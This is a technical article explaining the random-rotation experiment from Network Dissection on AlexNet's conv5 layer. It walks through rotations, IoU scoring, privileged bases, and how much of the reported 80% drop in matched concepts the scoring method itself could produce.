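# Random rotation of a layer's unit basis and the drop in measured interpretability

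## Units, bases and how a unit is matched to a concept

Random rotation of a layer's unit basis is a test of whether the individual units of an artificial neural network carry meaning of their own. A unit is one output of a layer, and researchers often study image-recognition networks one unit at a time. For example, they call a unit a grass detector if it gives high values wherever a photograph shows grass. The test replaces every unit in a layer with a random mixture of all the layer's units, without losing information, and then counts how many human concepts the mixtures match. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, ran the test on one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, and found that the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units had.

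Measured interpretability may drop after a random rotation because training aligns units with concepts, because the network's arithmetic gives the unit axes a special role, or because the scoring method does badly on mixtures of units. Distinguishing these explanations requires a little linear algebra and a close look at the score.

### Units and directions

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 filters and a 13-by-13 grid of positions. The output channel of each filter is one *unit*, so a unit has one number, its activation, at each of the 169 positions. Each position therefore has 256 activations, one per unit, which form a vector, or a point in a space with 256 axes. The *unit basis* is the coordinate system in which each axis is the activation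 of one unit.

To compute an activation, the layer multiplies the values in a small window of the previous layer by learned weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through an activation function. AlexNet uses the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The layer applies the ReLU to each unit separately, so whether unit 17 ends up at zero depends only on the sum for unit 17.

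A *direction* is more general than a unit, and any 256 weights define one. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives one number per image location, as with a unit. This number measures how far the activation vector extends along the direction. A unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the other 255 are 0.

The meaningful directions in a network need not be units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats networks as representing properties of the input, which it calls features, by directions. Its standard example is the word embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen". The embedding space therefore has a gender direction, although no single coordinate need be related to gender. The paper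 also gives a case where the direction and the unit coincide, the curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1, another image network.

### What a rotation keeps

An orthogonal matrix is a square table of numbers whose rows all have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another. In symbols, QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is Q with rows and columns exchanged and I is the matrix that changes nothing. Multiplying a vector by Q describes the same point in a turned coordinate system, and multiplying the result by Qᵀ turns it back. (Some orthogonal matrices also mirror the space. The ones that matter here only rotate it.)

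Suppose a layer has just two units, with activations a₁ and a₂, and turn the axes by 45 degrees. The two *rotated units* are

r₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and r₂ = (a₂ − a₁)/√2.

An image location with activations (3, 1) now has coordinates (2.83, −1.41), and a location with (1, 2) has (2.12, 0.71). The rotation doesn't change the lengths of these two vectors (√10 and √5), the distance between them (√5), or the angle between them.

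Rotation also preserves linear readouts, which are weighted sums of the kind a later layer might compute. For example, 2a₁ − a₂ gives 5 at the first location and 0 at the second. Rotating the weights (2, −1) in the same way gives (0.71, −2.12), and applying these to the rotated units again gives 5 and 0. In general, a weighted sum of the rotated units can extract anything that a weighted sum of the original units can.

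Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the general form for a two-layer network without activation functions. Its output is W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers. If an orthogonal matrix O rotates the first layer's output and the second layer undoes the rotation, the network computes W₂O⁻¹OW₁x, which is the same function. A unit in such a network could represent anything, because every rotation of the layer gives the same function.

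The ReLU removes this freedom. In the two-unit example, it leaves (3, 1) unchanged because both numbers are positive. If the rotation comes first, the ReLU turns (2.83, −1.41) into (2.83, 0), which is (2, 2) in the original coordinates. The order of the two operations changes the result, so the ReLU, unlike a weighted sum, depends on where the axes are.

When a layer of 256 units is randomly rotated, each rotated unit is a weighted sum of all 256 original units. The squares of its weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 in size, positive or negative, and no original unit dominates.

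### How network dissection scores a unit

Bau and colleagues use *network dissection* to decide whether a unit matches a concept. The method treats the unit as a segmentation program that marks the pixels belonging to a car or a patch of grass, and compares the unit's marks with marks made by people. It only runs images forward through a finished network and needs no further training.

The images come from Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which merges five earlier collections and covers 1,197 concepts in six categories: objects, scenes, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but a scene or texture label applies to a whole image. Software assigned each pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, give the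 example of a black pixel on a cat's left front leg, which counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". A scene concept has 38 sample images on average, a texture 140 and an object 491.

For each unit k, the method first collects the activations at every location of every Broden image. It then sets a threshold T(k) so that only the top 0.5% lie above it:

P(a > T(k)) = 0.005.

On a 13-by-13 grid, a unit passes its threshold at fewer than one location per image on average, though it may pass at dozens of locations in one image and at none in the next hundred. Each unit has its own threshold, so units with small activations overall are compared on equal terms with units whose activations are large.

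The grid is much coarser than the human labels, so the method enlarges each activation map to the labels' resolution by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between grid points with weighted averages of their neighbours. The pixels whose values reach T(k) form a binary mask M(k, x), where x is the image. The mask does not preserve how far each pixel's value is above or below the threshold.

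Now the method can compare the mask with L(c, x), the set of pixels that people labelled with concept c. The measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the overlap of two regions divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(k, x) ∩ L(c, x)| / Σ |M(k, x) ∪ L(c, x)|.

The bars denote the number of pixels, and both sums run over all images that have at least one label of the same category as c. Otherwise a texture detector, for example, would score lower because of photographs whose textures nobody labelled.

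For example, suppose the concept is "lamp" and there are three images with object labels. In the first image, the mask covers 6 pixels and the lamp covers 8, with 4 in common, so the union is 6 + 8 − 4 = 10. The second image contains a lamp of 8 pixels that the unit misses. The third has no lamp, but the mask covers 2 pixels. The overlaps add up to 4 and the unions to 10 + 8 + 2 = 20, so the IoU is 0.20. Missed lamps and false alarms both lower the score because they add to the total union.

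A unit counts as a *concept detector* if its IoU with some concept exceeds 0.04. If several concepts exceed this threshold, the method matches the unit only to the one with the highest IoU. The layer's score is the number of different concepts with at least one detector, which Bau and colleagues call the number of *unique detectors*.

MIT CSAIL, where the method originated, has published the scores of all 256 conv5 units of a network trained on photographs of places. Of these units, 99 pass the cut-off, and they cover 61 concepts. The six units whose best label is "tree" together add one to the count, as do the five "grass" units. "Skyscraper" counts twice, once as an object and once as a scene. Objects supply 31 of the 61 concepts and textures 19. The best unit, a car detector, has an IoU of only 0.19, lower than that of the invented lamp unit. The units that Bau and colleagues showcase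 on the project's website, most of them from larger networks, reach 0.293 at best.

The IoU values are this low partly because a mask holds only about 0.5% of the pixels. If a concept fills 10% of the pixels, the IoU cannot go much above 0.005/0.1 = 0.05, even if the whole mask falls inside the concept. An IoU of 0.05 can therefore come from a mask that lies almost entirely inside a large concept or from one that loosely matches a small concept.

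The cut-off of 0.04 is a convention, and the count depends on it. In the MIT CSAIL list, another ten units have scores that round to 0.04 but are just below it. Lowering the cut-off to 0.035 would include all ten and raise the number of concepts from 61 to 67. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that different thresholds give different counts, but report that the ranking of networks stays stable. The 0.5% activation threshold is also a choice. A later script for running the method, *dissect_all.sh*, uses the top 1% of activations and keeps the minimum IoU at 0.04.

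Bau and colleagues tested whether the labels make sense to people, using paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each unit, raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of them. The raters found 194 of the 256 conv5 units of a place-trained AlexNet interpretable. For those units, they accepted 71% of the labels from network dissection and 91% of the descriptions written by other people. At conv1, the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The score is therefore a fair guide at conv5 but a poor one near the input, where Broden has too few labels for simple colours and textures. The score also does not count a unit's response to something outside the 1,197 concepts, even if people can easily see the pattern.

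### Three meanings of a privileged basis

Researchers often frame the question about units in terms of a *privileged basis*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the phrase where some aspect of a network's architecture, such as the ReLU, encourages features to align with the axes. Others use it more broadly, for any basis that differs measurably from a random one, whether because of the architecture, the training or both. This broader sense covers three claims that are easy to confuse.

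One condition is that the network's computation treats the unit axes differently from other directions. This depends on the architecture, so anyone can check it from the equations without looking at images. A layer with a ReLU meets the condition, but a word embedding does not, because one can apply an invertible linear transformation to the embedding and build the inverse into the weights that follow, which changes the coordinates but leaves the model's outputs the same.

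Another claim, a statistical one, is that the trained network's activations line up with the axes, so that a random rotation changes their distribution. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues stress that a privileged basis, in the sense of one the architecture favours, does not guarantee that features align with it. A network with more features to represent than units has to spread them over directions that are not axes.

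Some coordinates can also stand out when the architecture gives no reason for them to. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied the residual stream of a language model with 200 million parameters. The stream is a list of 1,280 running totals that layers read from and add to, which lets them pass information to one another. Rotating the stream, and the weights around it to match, leaves such a model's behaviour practically unchanged, so its axes should not be special. Yet in a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates took on extreme values. The researchers measured this with kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common. It was far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. They tentatively attribute the extreme values to Adam, the training algorithm,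 which rescales each weight's update separately and so depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

The claim about meaning is that the axes match concepts people recognise. Extreme values in a coordinate do not make it a detector, so evidence for this claim has to include human labels. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, found that activations in small trained networks cluster around the axes that the activation function singles out, but cautions that such clustering over a whole data set only suggests that units stand for concepts. Establishing this would require dividing the data into human categories and checking whether each has a unit of its own. Network dissection does something close to this, and measures only how well units match human categories. A unit that responded cleanly to a pattern people have no word for would add nothing to the count of unique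 detectors, even though it would satisfy the architectural and statistical claims.

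## The rotation experiment of 2017 and its 2018 extension

Bau and colleagues designed the rotation experiment to decide between two explanations of why single units match concepts. The first, which might be called the *any-direction hypothesis*, is that most directions in a layer's space match an interpretable concept. If so, a unit that detects lamps is unremarkable, because a random mixture of units would usually match some concept too. The second, the *special-basis hypothesis*, is that such directions are unusual, and that units match concepts because learning converges to a basis in which single units line up with the factors that explain the images.

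The any-direction hypothesis was the default in 2017 because Szegedy and colleagues had concluded in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013) that random mixtures of high-level units are as meaningful as the units themselves. If concepts appear in most directions, a rotation should replace some concepts with others but leave their number about the same, whereas the number should fall if learning has found a special basis.

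Zhou and colleagues reworded the any-direction hypothesis in their extended 2018 journal paper. In their version, interpretability belongs to the representation as a whole and is a generic property of its typical directions. The prediction is the same, but the new wording makes it clearer that the count must fall over a large sample of directions to refute the hypothesis, and that a few random directions matching nothing would not be enough.

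### Drawing the rotation

The experiment used conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories, such as kitchen and coast. The training labels gave only the scene category, so a conv5 unit that detects lamps is a by-product of learning to recognise rooms.

A fair test needs a rotation that favours no direction over any other. Bau and colleagues filled a 256-by-256 matrix A with independent random numbers from a bell curve and applied the Gram–Schmidt procedure to its columns. The procedure takes the columns in order, subtracts from each the parts that point along the columns already processed, and rescales what is left to length 1. The new columns form the orthogonal matrix Q. A second matrix, R, holds the amounts subtracted and the lengths, so that A = QR. Because the entries of A are independent bell-curve numbers, its columns are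 equally likely to point in any direction, and so are the columns of Q.

Flipping the signs of a column of Q and of the matching row of R leaves their product unchanged, and numerical software may choose these signs by a rule that makes Q less than fully random. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) therefore required the diagonal of R to be positive, which leaves only one choice of signs. Their released code makes this correction, then flips the sign of one more row if Q would otherwise include a reflection. The result is always a pure rotation, an element of SO(256).

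An orthogonal matrix mixes the units without stretching or flattening any direction, so a drop in the score cannot come from lost information. An arbitrary random matrix would also have mixed the units, but it could have stretched some directions and nearly flattened others, and the lost information might then have lowered the score.

### The result at full rotation

Let f(x) be the conv5 activations of an image x. At every image location, Bau and colleagues replaced the vector of 256 activations with r = Qf(x). They then ran network dissection on the 256 rotated units, using the same concepts and the same IoU cut-off of 0.04, and found 80% fewer unique detectors than among the original units. MIT CSAIL has published scores for the conv5 units of a longer-trained snapshot of the network. Those units cover 61 concepts, so an 80% drop would leave about 12.

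This result contradicts the any-direction hypothesis, at least for interpretability as network dissection measures it. Bau and colleagues wrote on the project's website that "interpretability is not isotropic in representation space", meaning that it varies with direction. David Bau was more careful about the cause in an April 2017 blog post announcing the paper, where he called the result a hint that networks may be breaking problems down in ways people can understand.

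The 80% refers to concepts, not units. Several units often match the same concept, so a layer can lose many detectors before it loses a concept, and the percentage doesn't show how many of the 256 rotated units still passed the cut-off. The count didn't fall to zero, because some random mixtures do match a concept. This is consistent with the special-basis hypothesis, which only requires such matches to be unusual.

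### Partial rotations and how to read α

Bau and colleagues also rotated the basis partially, using fractional powers Q^α, where α ranges from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). They plotted the count at steps of 0.2 and found that it decreases as the rotation grows.

In two dimensions, if Q turns the axes by 45 degrees, the fractional power Q^0.5 turns them by 22.5 degrees. The first rotated unit is 0.92a₁ + 0.38a₂ at 22.5 degrees and 0.71a₁ + 0.71a₂ at the full 45 degrees. A rotation of a 256-dimensional space consists of 128 such turns, each in its own plane and by its own angle. The planes are perpendicular to one another and generally not aligned with the unit axes. The Schur decomposition, a standard calculation, finds the planes and angles. The released code then multiplies every angle by α and reassembles the matrix. Increasing α from 0 to 1 moves the basis from its starting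 position to Q along the shortest path through the set of rotations.

How much of the original unit remains at a given α? A turn by an angle θ leaves a vector in the plane with a component of cos θ along its old direction. Each unit axis lies partly in every one of the 128 planes, so the weight that a rotated unit keeps on its original axis is a weighted average of 128 cosines. Averaging over all 256 units gives every plane the same weight. For a large random Q, the angles θ₁, …, θ₁₂₈ lie almost evenly between 0 and 180 degrees (π in radians), so an integral approximates the sum:

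mean weight on the original axis = (1/128) Σ cos(αθⱼ) ≈ (1/π) ∫₀^π cos(αθ) dθ = sin(πα)/(πα).

The formula gives about 0.90 at α = 0.25, 0.64 at α = 0.5 and 0 at α = 1. Since the squared weights of a rotated unit add up to 1, it also shows roughly how much weight is left for the other 255 units. At the five values that Bau and colleagues plotted, the figures are:

| α | Mean weight on the original unit | Its share of the squared weights | Typical size of each other weight |
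|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 88% | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 57% | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 5% | 0.06 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.06 |

α therefore measures the fraction of the angle covered. At α = 0.5, a rotated unit's weight on its original unit is still about 13 times as large as its typical weight on any other unit. At α = 0.8, the ratio is still about four. The original unit's weight becomes similar to the others only near α = 1.

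However, each unit's share of the signal depends on the size of its activations as well as on these weights. If unit 17 rarely rises above 1 while dozens of other units often reach 50, the others can obscure its signal at a modest α, even with small weights. A detector therefore disappears faster when its activations are small compared with those of the rest of the layer.

The count falls further as the basis moves away from the units, so the drop at α = 1 is unlikely to be due to one unlucky basis. The gradual decline does little to explain the drop, however, because two explanations predict it. If training has aligned the units with concepts, larger rotations should lower the count more. A score that does badly on mixtures would produce the same curve, since the rotated units become more mixed as α grows.

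### Where in the network the rotation takes place

The name "conv5" could refer to the layer's weighted sums or to the values after the ReLU. The ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating before it would be a different experiment from rotating after it. The paper does not specify which values it rotates, but the released files show which.

Bau and colleagues ran AlexNet in Caffe, a software library that stores each layer's output in a named array. MIT CSAIL published a network definition for a Places205 AlexNet trained without dropout (a technique that switches off random units during training). This network has the same architecture as the one in the rotation experiment. In its definition, the ReLU after conv5 reads the array "conv5" and overwrites it with the result. Caffe's documentation describes this as a way to save memory and shows the same arrangement in the library's own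 reference network.

The script that Bau and colleagues used to record activations runs the whole network, then fetches the array "conv5", multiplies it by the rotation matrix and saves the product. By then the ReLU has overwritten the original sums, so the experiment rotated activations after the ReLU, when every value was zero or positive. The rotated units can still be negative, as one was in the two-unit example.

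The script also makes clear that the later layers of AlexNet never received rotated values. The network ran as usual, and the rotation changed only the saved record of what it had computed. (Anyone who wants to repeat the test should use the Caffe version of the script. The PyTorch version accepts the same rotation settings but never applies them.)

### Why the rotation costs no accuracy

Bau and colleagues argue that the rotated layer is exactly as useful for classification as the original. They write the whole network as g(f(x)), where f covers everything up to conv5 and g everything after it. They then define a new upper part,

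g′(r) = g(Qᵀr).

The new part first recovers the original activations from the rotated ones, r = Qf(x), by computing Qᵀr = QᵀQf(x) = f(x). It then proceeds as before, so the network's output for each image is unchanged. Two representations can therefore support equally good classification, or have equal discriminative power, even though one matches 80% fewer concepts than the other. Bau and colleagues conclude that discriminative power neither guarantees interpretability nor requires it.

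The first step in g has to undo the rotation, because the next operation after the ReLU is max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each unit in each 3-by-3 window of locations. In the earlier example, the two locations have activations (3, 1) and (1, 2), and pooling over both gives (3, 2). After the 45-degree rotation, the same locations have coordinates (2.83, −1.41) and (2.12, 0.71), and pooling gives (2.83, 0.71). Undoing the rotation at this point gives (1.5, 2.5) instead of (3, 2). The largest value along a tilted axis can come from a different location than the largest value along a unit axis, and pooling discards the other values, so no later step can recover them.

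The new network g′ is therefore AlexNet with an extra layer that immediately restores the original units. A researcher who dissected that layer would find all the lost concepts again. The argument proves that the rotated activations contain the same information as the original ones, but it does not show whether layers that work directly on rotated values could learn the task equally well.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on an AlexNet trained on Places365, a collection of 1.6 million photographs in 365 scene categories. They froze all layers up to and including pool5, a max-pooling layer, and replaced the three layers above it with new ones. The new layers received either the original pool5 output or the same output after a full random rotation. Retraining raised the network's accuracy from 50.3% to 51.9% without the rotation and to 51.7% with it.

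The small difference is unsurprising, because the test rotates pool5 and not conv5. The layer that follows pool5, called fc6, begins with weighted sums of its inputs, and rotated weights give the same sums on rotated inputs, so no extra layer is necessary. Moreover, if the new weights start as bell-curve random numbers and training uses ordinary gradient descent, the rotated and unrotated conditions are statistically equivalent. Rotating such starting weights gives equally typical starting weights, and every update rotates along with them. The gap of 0.2 percentage points may then reflect nothing more than different random starts. (The equivalence would fail for Adam, whose updates depend on the coordinates.)

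Retraining shows that the upper layers can work without inputs that align with concepts. But the frozen lower layers still compute the original 256 conv5 units before pool5. Neither the equation nor the retraining produces a network that reaches the same accuracy without forming those units.

### Repeated rotations and individual detectors

The 2017 paper reports the drop for one network. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two others, the Places365 AlexNet and an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 object classes. The number of unique detectors fell in both, and it fell more in the Places365 network. Zhou and colleagues attribute the larger drop to that network having had more unique detectors before rotation.

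A single Q already supplies 256 random directions, so the drop was unlikely to come from an unlucky choice of Q, and the repeats make that even less likely. The ImageNet result adds more, because it shows that the drop does not depend on training with scenes. All three networks are AlexNets, though, and both papers report detector counts after rotation only for conv5. Bau and colleagues evidently ran more experiments than they published, since the list of result files in their code includes rotated runs for all five convolutional layers, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

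Zhou and colleagues also compared individual detectors for five concepts. For each concept, they picked the unit with the highest IoU in conv5 of the Places network and the best unit after a random rotation. They then compared the image patches that activated each unit most strongly. For most of the concepts, the original unit had both the higher IoU and the more convincing patches.

Heads were an exception. The top patches for the best rotated unit looked so consistent that a person who saw only those would probably have called it a head detector, but its IoU over the whole data set was lower than that of the original unit. The top patches come from the few images where a unit responds most strongly, while the IoU covers every location above the top-0.5% threshold and also counts the heads that the unit missed. A mixture can respond to heads at its highest activations but respond to other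 things, or miss many heads, at slightly lower ones. This may help explain why the experiment disagrees with earlier judgements that relied on top images, and it means that the size of the gap between units and mixtures depends on how it is measured.

### The missing test on an untrained network

The any-direction hypothesis is about where concepts lie in the space, so a drop under rotation counts against it whatever the cause. The special-basis hypothesis adds that learning converges to the special basis, and the natural control for this claim is to rotate an untrained network. An untrained AlexNet has random weights but the same architecture as a trained one, including the ReLU after conv5. If its count stayed level under rotation while the trained network's count fell, training would be responsible for the difference. If both counts fell by a similar proportion, the architecture or the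 score would be enough to produce a gap.

Bau and colleagues dissected an untrained AlexNet as a baseline for comparing training methods. Neither the 2017 paper nor the extension reports rotating it, and the list of result files has only one entry for the untrained network, for conv5 without rotation. The published experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of training from effects that the ReLU or the scoring method would produce without training.

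The control would be simple to run but would need careful interpretation. In the Places205 network, Bau and colleagues found that detectors for objects and parts begin to appear only after about 10,000 training steps. An untrained conv5 probably has few concepts above the cut-off, so even a large proportional drop might mean losing only two or three. Comparing IoU values before and after rotation would be more sensitive than counting how many exceed 0.04.

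A more informative version would measure the gap between units and random mixtures of them throughout training. The list of result files includes about twenty snapshots of the Places205 network, from the first training step to beyond the two-millionth, with several from the first hundred steps, but no rotated versions of them. Rotating each snapshot would show whether units already score higher than random mixtures at the start, or whether the gap appears as the object detectors form.

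## What the score does to a mixture of units

Arithmetic can show how much of the 80% drop the score could produce by itself, even without a rotated untrained network for comparison. The scoring rules favour a unit that responds to one concept over a mixture that responds to many, but the cut-off can only exaggerate or hide an existing difference between two bases.

### Why mixtures fall below the cut-off

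A typical weight in a rotated unit is 1/16 in size. Even the largest of the 256 weights is usually only about 0.18, and its square is about 3% of the sum of the squared weights.

Suppose unit 17 detects lamps and its activation reaches 80 at a lamp. A rotated unit with a weight of 1/16 on unit 17 receives 5 from it. The rotated unit receives about the same amount from any other unit that reaches 80 and has a similar weight, whether that unit detects grass, cars or windows. About half of the weights are positive, so more than a hundred units can push the rotated unit towards its threshold. Its top 0.5% of activations therefore tend to come from many concepts.

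The IoU falls quickly as a mask spreads over more concepts. Take a mask that covers 0.5% of all pixels and divide it evenly among k concepts that do not overlap, each covering 1% of the pixels. The mask shares 0.5/k percent of the pixels with each concept, so

IoU = (0.5/k) / (0.5 + 1 − 0.5/k) = 1/(3k − 1).

A mask that covers half of one concept and nothing else has an IoU of 0.5. If a mask of the same size is split evenly across eight concepts of equal size, its IoU with each is 0.043, just above the cut-off of 0.04. With nine concepts the IoU drops to 0.038 and the mask fails. Every pixel of that mask still lies inside a labelled concept, and it fails only because network dissection compares it with one concept at a time.

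More generally, if the mask covers a share m of the pixels and each concept a share p, the mask passes as long as k < 26m/(m + p). For m = 0.5%, this gives:

| Share of pixels in each concept | IoU if the mask lies inside one concept | Most concepts the mask can cover evenly and still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 12 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 8 |
| 2% | 0.25 | 5 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 2 |
| 12% | 0.042 | 1 |
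| 12.5% | 0.040 | none |

A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels cannot reach 0.04 at all, however well a unit detects it. (The limits are approximate, because the IoU sums only over images with a label of the concept's category, and a unit's mask may cover more or less than 0.5% of those.)

A real mixture's mask may be split unevenly among concepts, and it passes if it overlaps enough with any one of them. If a concept covers 1% of the pixels, the mask passes once 12% of the mask falls inside that concept. Because this threshold is low, a rotated unit that fails has usually spread its strongest activations very widely.

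The score may be right to treat mixtures this way. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes a common model in which a unit with several meanings responds to one concept OR another. A label that names only one of those concepts is too specific and should score lower than the full description. In the paper's example, a unit responds to two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The label "pet" has an IoU of 1, "dog" 0.67, "cat" 0.33 and "animal" 0.5.

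Oikarinen, Yan and Weng turned this idea into two checks, which they ran on 18 metrics for labelling units in vision and language models. The first check removes half of a concept's labels at random, and the second adds random false labels until the concept is twice as large. Either change should lower the score of a correct label. IoU fell for 94% of units in the first check and 99.8% in the second, and was one of only five metrics to pass both. Recall, which they define as the share of a unit's strongest inputs that contain the concept, never fell in the second check.

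By this standard, a nine-concept mixture correctly gets a low IoU for each single concept. The low scores show only that no single Broden label describes the mixture, which may still have another description.

### Bell curves and rare strong activations

A theorem about random directions gives another reason to expect mixtures to do badly. Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* that, under suitable conditions, most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian, or bell-shaped. A projection consists of the data points' coordinates along one direction, so each rotated unit is a projection. The theorem describes the limit as the number of dimensions goes to infinity, but *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives bounds for a fixed number of dimensions, such as conv5's 256.

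A good detector, by contrast, is zero or low at most locations and high at a few, which makes its top 0.5% a natural group. On a bell curve, the top 0.5% begins 2.58 standard deviations above the mean, and no gap separates the values just above this point from those just below. In a mixture of many units, such high values often arise because several moderate contributions add up by chance. The bell shape alone does not prove this, because the theorem describes only how the values are distributed and does not rule out that the highest ones all come from lamps.

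The theorem also requires most data points to have nearly the same length and most pairs to be nearly perpendicular. Conv5 activations probably violate both conditions. After the ReLU, no activation is negative, so two activation vectors are exactly perpendicular only if no unit is active in both. Their lengths presumably vary, since an image of a crowded street should activate more units than an image of a blank wall.

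Unequal lengths affect which pixels the masks include. Lengths here are measured from the layer's average activation vector, because adding a constant to a rotated unit moves its threshold by the same amount and leaves the mask unchanged. Along a random direction, a vector of length L has a coordinate of typical size L/16. If a location of ordinary length has a 0.5% chance of passing the threshold, a location with twice that length has a chance of almost 10%, because its coordinate only needs to be 1.29 of its own standard deviations above the mean. The masks of different rotated units should therefore share many locations where the layer as a whole is very active, whatever those locations show.

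Rare, strong activations also explain how some rotated units can still match a concept. For example, unit 17 might be 200 above its usual level at 0.1% of all pixels, all of them inside lamps, while lamps cover 1% of all pixels. If the other units together add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5, the rotated unit's threshold is about 13 above its mean.

If the weight on unit 17 is 0.18, the unit adds 36 at those pixels, and nearly all of them enter the mask. The IoU is 0.1/(0.5 + 1 − 0.1) = 0.07, so the mixture counts as a lamp detector even though 255 other units contribute to it. If the weight is 1/16, unit 17 adds 12.5, slightly fewer than half of its pixels enter the mask, and the IoU is 0.03. The mixture passes if the weight is above about 0.07, which would be true for roughly 33 of the 256 rotated units. A unit with rare, strong activations can therefore make dozens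 of mixtures count as detectors of the same concept, while a unit with weaker activations may not produce any.

### A cut-off cannot create a difference

None of this shows that the gap is an artefact, because the score would penalise the original units in the same way if they were random mixtures too. If the unit basis had no special relation to the activations and was itself a random draw from all possible bases, an independent random rotation would give another random draw. The original and rotated bases would be interchangeable, so any number calculated from them would be as likely to be highest for the original as for any of the others, whatever the activation threshold, cut-off or list of concepts.

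The repeated rotations by Zhou and colleagues can therefore serve as a randomisation test, which compares an observed value with values from random rearrangements of the same data. The rank p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(1 + N),

where N is the number of rotations and b is the number of rotated bases that match at least as many concepts as the original. It bounds the probability of so high a rank if the unit basis is a random draw.

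With ten rotations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 rotations, and reaching 0.01 takes 99. The 2017 experiment used one full rotation, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/2. Its partial rotations don't count as further draws because they all lie on the path to the same Q. Zhou and colleagues ran ten rotations on each of two separately trained networks. If the original basis ranked first in both, the combined probability would be at most 1/121.

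The 1/11 figure depends only on rank, and the size of the gap makes chance a far less plausible explanation. If about 12 of 61 concepts remain after a rotation, and they appear almost independently of one another, the count should vary between rotations with a standard deviation of at most √12, or about 3.5. The original count would then be about 14 standard deviations above the average for rotations. This calculation is rough, but only a very large error would change the conclusion.

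The test shows only that the unit basis is not a random draw. It does not identify what makes the basis special, and the reason need not involve concepts. For example, units after a ReLU are never negative, whereas almost every random direction gives some negative values. This difference alone distinguishes the unit basis from a random one, even in an untrained network, and it can affect the score, which depends on sign.

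### Reversing signs without mixing

Network dissection scores a unit using only its highest values. This suits units after a ReLU, where a high value means the unit has detected something and zero means it has not. If a_k is a lamp detector, −a_k contains the same information, but its lowest values are at lamps and its highest value, zero, occurs wherever the unit is off.

The 0.5% rule then fails. If the unit is off at more than 0.5% of locations, the threshold for −a_k is zero. A mask of all pixels at or above the threshold covers everywhere the unit is off, which is most of the data set, and a mask of pixels strictly above it is empty. Neither mask covers the lamps. The large mask might pass the IoU cutoff for a few very large concepts, because the IoU of a mask that covers nearly everything is close to the concept's share of the pixels, but these would be much the same concepts for every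 reversed unit.

Reversing the signs of an even number of units is a rotation in which each new coordinate still depends on only one unit. In the scores published by MIT CSAIL, 99 detectors cover 61 concepts, with six detectors for trees and five for grass. Suppose that each unit has a one-half chance of being reversed, and that a reversed unit stops matching its concept and matches no other. A concept with one detector would then remain half the time, and a concept with two would remain three quarters of the time. On average, between 32 and 39 concepts would remain, depending on how the other 88 detectors are divided among the other 59 concepts, so the score would fall by a third to a half without any mixing of units.

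A simple control is to score both r and −r for each rotated unit, do the same for the original units, and count a concept if either r or −r matches it. Neither Bau and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report this control, but one can work out how much it could change the result.

Since −Q is as likely to be drawn as Q, the rotated units' lowest activations should match as many concepts on average as their highest. Counting both would at most double the matches, from 12 to about 24 in the example, while the original units would still match at least 61. The drop would shrink from 80% to no less than about 60%, so the one-sided threshold can account for at most a quarter of the drop, and most of it must come from mixing.

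### Counting concepts and counting detectors

The 80% drop is in the number of distinct concepts detected, so the 12 remaining concepts could have 12 detectors or 256. In the example of the strong lamp unit, 33 units detect lamps after rotation, compared with one before, so the number of detectors rises while the number of concepts stays the same. Masks that share the layer's most active locations would have a similar effect, because many rotated units would match the same few concepts.

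Bau and colleagues report both counts when they compare random starting weights, the effect of dropout and layers of different widths, but only unique detectors for the rotation. Zhou and colleagues prefer this count because it reflects the diversity and coverage of the concepts. They warn that it may favour large networks, but this does not matter here because the layer has 256 coordinates before and after rotation. The total would still be useful because it would show whether few random directions match any concept or many match the same ones. The second result, a high total, would be closer to the any-direction hypothesis than the 80% figure suggests.

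### How much the 80% depends on the thresholds

Bau and colleagues call their qualitative results insensitive to the IoU cut-off because the ranking of networks stays stable. A stable ranking supports a comparison such as ResNet above AlexNet, but it does not test whether the size of the drop under rotation is also stable. If a rotation replaced every one-concept mask with a nine-concept mask of the kind described above, the number of detectors would fall by 100% at a cut-off of 0.04 and not at all at 0.035, even though the masks are the same.

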